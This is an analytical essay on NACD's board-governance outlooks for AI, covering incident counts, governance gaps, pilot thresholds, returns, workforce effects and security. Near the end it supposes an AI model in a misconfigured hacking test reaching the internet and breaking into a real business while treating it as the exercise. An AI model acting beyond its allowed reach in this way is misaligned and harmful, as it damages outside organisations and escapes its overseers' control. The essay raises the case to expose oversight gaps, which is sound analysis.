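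The counts also aren't adjusted for how much people use AI. If use had doubled in a year when incidents rose by 55 percent, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by about 22 percent. A board that wants to know whether its systems are getting safer needs this kind of rate, calculated from the company's own records.

Pirchalski and Herndon suggested that the rise in incidents probably had several causes, including immature governance and a lack of board engagement. They cited figures showing that only 14 percent of boards discussed AI at every meeting and that 45 percent had never had it on the agenda. But the kinds of incident that have increased most don't fit this explanation well. Booth reported that malicious uses, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Better governance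 at an ordinary company would do little to stop criminals from making deepfakes, although the company's board could ask how well staff are prepared for them.

Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed organizations about their own incidents, which makes the results more relevant to boards. Eight percent reported at least one incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those affected, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, and the share that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 percent. The figures for affected organizations are less certain because they come from a small part of the sample.

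### Governance spending and AI adoption

The second forecast was that companies would invest too little in AI governance, which would lag behind adoption. Pirchalski and Herndon cited a 2024 EY survey in which 95 percent of senior leaders said their organizations were investing in AI, but only 34 percent were incorporating AI governance and 32 percent were addressing bias in AI models. They also cited a PwC survey in which 11 percent of executives said they were implementing responsible AI practices across their organizations.

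These figures show that many companies had adopted AI without much governance, but not how much they spent on either. A company with one small trial counts as investing in AI, and it may not need much governance yet. Pirchalski and Herndon also gave no standard for how much investment would be enough, which makes "underinvest" hard to test.

Their broader claim that governance would lag is easier to check. NACD's 2025 survey asked public company boards what they had done about AI:

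| What the board had done | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for a full-board discussion | 62% |
| Asked management about future workforce needs | 53% |
| Asked for updates on data governance | 53% |
| Assessed the risks of AI | 49% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% |
| Added AI oversight to committee charters | 27% |
| Conducted an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% |
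| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | 9% |

NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2025) summed up the results as "Board Focus Improves While Governance Practices Lag", which seems fair. Talking about AI is easier and quicker than setting up controls, so some delay is natural. It is more worrying that few boards had asked for an audit, because a company can't govern systems it doesn't know about.

The 62 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because a board that set aside time once would have given the same answer as one that did so at every meeting. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* describes a global survey from late 2025 in which about a quarter of directors said their boards discussed AI at every meeting.

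Private company boards show a similar pattern. In NACD's 2025 *Survey Analysis* of these boards, 62 percent of respondents set aside agenda time for AI, but only 18 percent had added AI oversight to committee charters. NACD compared the 62 percent figure with 23 percent in 2023, but the earlier figure counted boards that discussed AI regularly, so the real increase was probably smaller. Only 65 people answered the 2025 question about agenda time.

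Companies themselves have made more progress. The share of organizations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The average score across organizations for how fully they had adopted these practices rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, so most were still introducing them.

Stanford HAI also reports that 41 percent of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1 percent of revenue. Comparing it with the company's AI spending would be more useful, but the survey results don't include that figure. More respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle (59 percent) than limited budgets (48 percent), so more money alone might not solve the problem.

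The forecast was therefore broadly right about governance practices, but the claim about investment remains unproven. Boards still feel behind. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) found that the biggest challenge boards expected to face was keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies.

### Weak data foundations

Pirchalski and Herndon's third forecast was that trouble adopting AI would make more companies recognize how poor their data was. They argued that generative AI tools alone offer no lasting advantage, because any company can buy the same ones as its competitors. A company can do better by adapting AI to its own business and using data that others don't have, but only if that data is accurate and well organized.

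The reasoning is sound and doesn't depend on the cited figures, which are weaker. Precisely, which sells data integrity software, found that 62 percent of organizations called a lack of data governance a major barrier to AI. Anomalo, which sells tools for monitoring data quality, found that every data leader surveyed reported quality problems. A board learns very little from a result of 100 percent, because almost any large database contains some errors. Directors would learn more by asking which errors affect the company's most important uses of AI.

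### Who is responsible for AI

To close these gaps, Pirchalski and Herndon wanted boards to know which executives were responsible for AI governance. They suggested the following division:

| Executive | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Fit with corporate strategy, and returns on AI investments |
| Chief technology officer | Direction of AI adoption and use |
| Chief risk or compliance officer | Risks from AI systems across the company |
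| Chief legal officer | Changes in policy and regulation |
| Chief data officer | Accuracy and privacy of data |
| Chief AI officer | Parts of all these duties, with some separate areas of focus |

The list is a useful starting point, but it omits the head of information security. Stanford HAI found that information security was the function most often responsible for AI governance, at 21 percent of organizations. The chief AI officer's duties also overlap with everyone else's. If a chatbot leaks customer data, four of these executives could reasonably expect another to deal with it, so a board should ask who would make the final decision.

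The *2025 Governance Outlook* warned against "governance washing", in which a company professes principles for responsible AI without putting them into practice. It advised boards to request regular risk assessments, talk to technical staff as well as risk and legal experts, and make sure employees at all levels receive training.

The 2025 Governance Outlook acknowledged that AI governance is hard to measure, since much of its value lies in preventing harm. It proposed customer trust in AI projects, organizational transparency and executives' understanding of their roles as indicators. All three are vague, and management could easily report good results on them. The share of the company's AI systems that have passed a risk assessment in the past year would be harder to inflate.

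KUNGFU.AI sells AI strategy and governance advice to boards and executives, according to the description at the end of the article. The firm benefits if directors think their existing governance is inadequate, and all three forecasts suggest that it is. The public incident data and NACD's later survey give some independent support for the first two forecasts, but not for the conclusion that a company needs a consultant.

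### Amazon's case for security and speed

Crosett and Kraemer of Amazon Web Services addressed a problem similar to NACD's first dilemma. Many companies believe they must choose between innovating quickly and staying secure. Crosett and Kraemer argued that this conflict comes largely from how companies organize the work.

When security staff inspect a product only after it is built, any flaw they find causes delay because developers have to redo part of their work. Crosett and Kraemer would put security specialists in the small team that builds the product, under a single manager dedicated to that product. The company's central security staff would set standards and supply automated protections for every team. For example, these protections could immediately stop a developer from exposing a customer database to the internet, when the developer might otherwise hear about the mistake weeks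 later.

They recommended running this system on a public cloud, where a company rents computing from a provider such as Amazon. These providers offer ready-made security tools. A company pays for what it uses, so it can try an idea cheaply and drop it if it fails.

The argument for finding flaws early is convincing no matter who makes it. It works best for mistakes that software can detect, such as a missing password. Generative AI can fail in ways that appear only after people have spent weeks testing it with unusual requests, and a company still has to choose between releasing the product and testing it longer. Crosett and Kraemer wrote little about AI specifically and did not address this case.

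Their evidence for the cloud is weaker. They named GE, Netflix and Capital One as companies that transformed their operations with it, but a few successes don't show how often moving to the cloud succeeds. Capital One is also an awkward example, because a provider's tools don't protect a company that sets them up badly. In 2019, an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall and copied data on about 100 million Americans from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud.

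Amazon earns money when companies move to its cloud, and NACD labeled the article "Partner Content Provided by Amazon". Amazon's interest is clearest in the questions for directors, which include whether the company will adopt the cloud's "more profound benefits". Directors could also ask what the move would cost over ten years and how hard it would be to change providers later.

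## The 2026 edition on returns, the workforce and security

When NACD released the 2026 edition in December 2025, most directors it surveyed expected AI to be part of their company's growth plans, but few companies had seen large gains from it. The edition focuses on how well companies carry out their strategies. Its survey article covers the workforce and returns on AI, and a second NACD article covers security and responsibility for AI systems.

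### Growth plans and modest results

In the survey, 76 percent of 363 respondents said AI investments would definitely or probably factor into their growth strategy for 2026. Van der Oord and Sikora report that most respondents rated their company's success in using AI for efficiency as slight or moderate, and that few companies had achieved significant revenue gains. One director said their organization had focused mainly on costs and too little on innovation.

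The 76 percent covers very different commitments, from a few chatbot subscriptions to rebuilding a product around AI. The success ratings are directors' impressions, based largely on what management tells them. But executives usually have reason to make their projects sound successful, so the modest ratings are fairly believable.

Sixty percent of respondents named strategy execution as the top area where board oversight should improve. Van der Oord and Sikora reasoned that many disruptions affect all competitors alike, so execution increasingly determines which companies succeed. Their reasoning depends on the strategy being right. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, an NACD guide for directors, reported that only 23 percent of boards had assessed how AI might disrupt their company's strategy. For example, a publisher could do very well at carrying out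 a plan to automate its study guides, even though students are about to replace those guides with a chatbot.

Shifting economic conditions again ranked first among the trends directors expected to affect performance. AI, regulation, geopolitics and competition for talent were also among the leading issues. NACD had not released the 2027 edition by December 5, 2026, but its quarterly surveys show AI rising further. Those surveys cover what will be on the board's agenda next quarter, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the annual survey's.

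In the first quarter of 2025, 27 percent of respondents chose AI. By December 2025, AI was tied with the economy for first place. In June 2026, it led among public company directors with 65 percent, according to the July *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026). Among private company directors, the share was 74 percent. Only 132 public company directors answered in June, but a rise from 27 to 65 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

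### Judging an AI pilot

Van der Oord and Sikora gave directors nine questions for management. They cover five main subjects:

- **Results:** whether AI has improved the core products, and which processes the company is redesigning or automating.
- **Thresholds:** what a pilot (a small trial) must achieve to count as a success, and which metrics track it.
- **Weak projects:** whether the company is strict about ending them.
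- **Scaling:** whether it has a clear plan for extending the successful ones.
- **Workforce:** whether it has a transition plan tied to its AI strategy, can find and train the right people fast enough, and can reorganize when the technology requires it.

These are better questions than most in the earlier editions, because management can answer several of them with a number or a date. But a board still can't tell from them what a good answer looks like. Sandlin and colleagues went further. They considered it a warning sign if a company has several pilots without thresholds set in advance, or if its leaders are reluctant to stop weak ones. They also suggested tracking the share of pilots that reach full use, and gave 15 to 25 percent as an example of a realistic threshold.

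That range needs careful interpretation because a company with eight pilots would meet it by extending only two, and management could raise the rate by testing only safe ideas. Sandlin and colleagues also wanted boards to protect promising experiments from premature funding cuts, a goal that can conflict with ending weak ones. Setting the threshold and the review date before a pilot starts makes it easier to do both.

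In an invented example, an insurer gives 40 claims handlers an AI tool that drafts letters to customers. Before the six-month pilot, management sets three thresholds: drafting time must fall by 20 percent, no more than 2 percent of letters may contain an error, and the average claim must settle in 27 days instead of 30.

Drafting time falls 40 percent, from 25 minutes to 15, and 1.5 percent of letters contain an error. But claims still take 29 days because a manager must approve every letter.

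If each of the 40 handlers writes eight letters a day, together they save about 53 hours a day, or 12,000 hours over 225 working days. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $600,000 a year, while the tool and the extra checking cost $400,000. The insurer gains the $600,000 only if it handles more claims, pays less overtime or employs fewer people. If the handlers spend the saved time waiting for approvals, the insurer has still spent the $400,000, and the delay has only moved from writing to approval.

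A board that asked only about productivity would hear that the pilot had beaten its target. If it also asked NACD's questions about thresholds and redesigning processes, it would learn that the pilot had missed a threshold, and it would go on to examine the approval step. Extending the tool to 400 handlers now would lengthen the queue. Management could instead let handlers send routine letters without approval for three months, check a sample of the letters for errors, and end the project if claims still take more than 27 days. The board's job is to check that management makes this decision on the agreed date, and to ask what the handlers will do with the time they save.

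### Evidence on returns in 2026

Software development shows a similar gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra coding may have made the releases better, but a board that counts lines of code would greatly overestimate what the company gained.

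Broader surveys also found limited returns around the time of the 2026 edition:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, September 2025 | 1,250 firms | 60% had minimal revenue and cost gains despite substantial investment |
| PwC, January 2026 | Chief executives worldwide | 12% had both cost and revenue benefits |
| IESE, October 2025–January 2026 | Chief executives and directors at 130 companies | 55% of directors saw no significant business results yet |

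PwC's figure is the strictest of the three because it excludes companies that only cut costs (BizTechReports, 2026). The survey by IESE, a business school, is looser because respondents decided for themselves what counted as significant (IESE Insight). All three figures predate the AI systems released later in 2026, so returns may have improved since.

In the survey PwC published in September 2026, 44 percent of directors still named significant investment without clear returns among the AI risks that most concerned them. Sikora (2026) reported in the January *NACD Quarterly Survey* that one respondent to NACD's December 2025 survey had asked, "Where is the ROI?" (return on investment).

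Protiviti reported in March 2026 that organizations whose boards regularly discuss AI had significantly higher returns from it. This is weak evidence that more board attention raises returns, because a company with successful AI projects also has more to tell its board, so the returns may be causing the discussions.

### Skills, staff cuts and the limits of saving money

In the 2024 edition's survey, only 17 percent of directors had asked management how AI would affect recruiting and workforce needs. In the 2026 edition, the workforce was central to NACD's advice. Respondents named insufficient organizational agility, shortages of skilled employees and a workforce that adapts poorly as the top three internal barriers to growth. Van der Oord and Sikora thought mismatched skills might matter more than the number of employees, because they could keep companies from getting the full value of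 AI.

About a quarter of respondents expected their workforce to shrink in 2026, while larger shares expected no change or growth. NACD didn't ask why the workforce would change, so the result doesn't show how many cuts directors attributed to AI. More than 30 percent of respondents also expected a recession, which could explain some of the cuts.

Kirsch (2025), in *Five Technologies Directors Should Prepare to Engage with in 2026*, cited figures from the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that put AI third among the reasons for layoffs in September 2025. The figures suggest that AI is leading to layoffs, although a company may prefer to blame AI when the real cause is falling sales.

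Kirsch interviewed Shelly Palmer, a consultant who sits on the board of the retailer 1-800-Flowers.com. Palmer argued that the strongest companies would invest in people and pair them with AI, while the weakest would treat AI as a short-term way to cut costs and would become less competitive. He considered layoffs inevitable but wanted boards to preserve institutional memory. Kirstie Tiernan, a board member at the accounting firm BDO USA, agreed that AI should be part of a company's talent strategy.

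Yet Tiernan also noted that most firms earning a financial return from AI had earned it through cost savings and productivity. Palmer's warning is therefore a prediction about the long run, and Kirsch's article offers no data to test it. Sandlin and colleagues described a plausible mechanism in which automating entry-level jobs can weaken the supply of future leaders. For example, an accounting firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may have nobody to promote ten years later.

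Companies may also save less money than managers expect. *AI and Productivity*, by LaMontagne, summarized MIT research suggesting that companies are already automating tasks but that replacing workers widely would probably cost too much. That supports caution about staff cuts even for a board that cares only about the next few years. AI prices and abilities change quickly, though, so management should redo the calculation regularly.

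A survey in Deloitte's *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI* found that boards often oversee the workforce and technological change separately. If the compensation committee discusses staffing and the audit committee discusses AI, each may assume that the other has asked for the transition plan.

### A role, an owner and continuous evaluation

Palmer also proposed that companies oversee AI systems somewhat as they oversee people. Each system would have a defined role, an accountable owner and continuous evaluation, and the board could see these arrangements. He suggested that boards ask for measures of accuracy, reliability and compliance, because headcount, staff engagement and turnover may miss much of AI's effect.

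The three parts depend on each other. The role defines what the system should and must not do, which gives the company something to evaluate it against. The owner has to act on the results. Evaluation has to continue after launch because, as Sandlin and colleagues explained, an AI model can give different answers to the same input, and its performance can worsen as real-world data drifts away from its training data.

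Giving each AI system one named owner is among the most useful ideas in the edition. It addresses the overlapping duties in KUNGFU.AI's list of executives from the previous year, because one person has to respond when a system fails. But the owner also needs the authority to switch the system off. AI features that a supplier adds to existing software, and tools that employees install themselves, can easily end up without an owner.

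Palmer expected workers to change from "AI trainers" into "AI supervisors". He compared this to a self-driving car, in which the driver eventually just names the destination. This is a problem for his proposal, because someone who only names the destination gets little practice at noticing mistakes. In PwC's survey of directors, 35 percent were concerned that overreliance on AI would weaken human judgment. The owner of an important system should probably keep doing some of its work by hand, or at least check a random sample.

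### AI in the boardroom

Directors were also using AI themselves in 2026, although survey estimates of how many vary widely. OnBoard (2026), which sells software for board meetings, found that 92 percent of directors used AI for board work. In a January survey of 200 US directors, 66 percent said their boards used AI in the boardroom, according to Business Wire. PwC found that 40 percent of directors use it in their oversight role.

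Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey asked. A director who asks a chatbot to summarize a long report is using AI for board work but may not think of it as oversight. OnBoard's respondents may also be unusually comfortable with technology. Deeper use was rare by any measure, and only 3 percent of boards in the Business Wire survey had fully integrated AI into risk oversight and strategic decisions.

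Rules have not kept up with this use. OnBoard found that 63 percent of boards had no formal AI policy and only 6 percent had an enforced one that required signatures and reviews. Deloitte reported that most organizations in a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies lacked policies specific to the board. Jørgensen (2026) reported in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled AI for board activities.

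Together these figures suggest that some directors use AI tools their companies have not approved. Board papers can contain merger plans and unpublished results, so a director who pastes them into a public chatbot creates the same risk that Deloitte described for employees in the 2024 edition. Directors should check their own use of unapproved AI before they ask management about it.

### AI as attacker and defender

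Kirsch wrote that attackers can use AI to write malicious code and break into networks, while defenders may use it to find new ways of stopping them. He also reported advice to keep watching for older dangers, including fraud and misconduct by staff and contractors. The article's questions for boards cover whether the company is investing in layered defenses, where its data is, who can access it, and whether the company could revoke that access. They also cover the risks to the organization of adopting a technology and of not adopting it.

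Security became a much larger part of the discussion in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, which Sikora described as specializing in finding software security flaws. In NACD's June survey, 43 percent of public company directors put cybersecurity on the next quarter's agenda, and some mentioned Mythos. One director said their company had already experienced fake AI voice messages. PwC found that 69 percent of directors named cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property among their main AI concerns, more than any other risk.

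The edition's division between attackers and defenders leaves out the possibility that a company's own AI system breaks into another organization's systems. For example, a software company might test an AI model's hacking skills in a supposedly closed simulation without realizing that a configuration mistake has connected the model to the internet. If the model treated everything it found as part of the exercise, it could break into a real business while carrying out its assigned task.

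The question about layered defenses is a good one for the business under attack, since the same protections can stop an intruder whether it comes from a criminal or a badly configured test. The edition would help the company running the test much less. Its question about adopting a technology concerns risks "to our organization", which could include lawsuits from outsiders, but it doesn't direct attention to the harm those outsiders suffer. Palmer's question about revoking access concerns data, although a company could usefully apply it to AI systems too.

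His three requirements would not be enough either. The model in this example has a defined task, and the break-in happens during evaluation. An accountable owner might catch the configuration mistake, but only if the job includes checking the test environment.

Most companies don't test AI models on hacking tasks, but many let AI systems send email, change software or use suppliers' services. Their directors could ask which outside systems the AI could reach if someone set it up incorrectly, and who would notice and be able to stop it.
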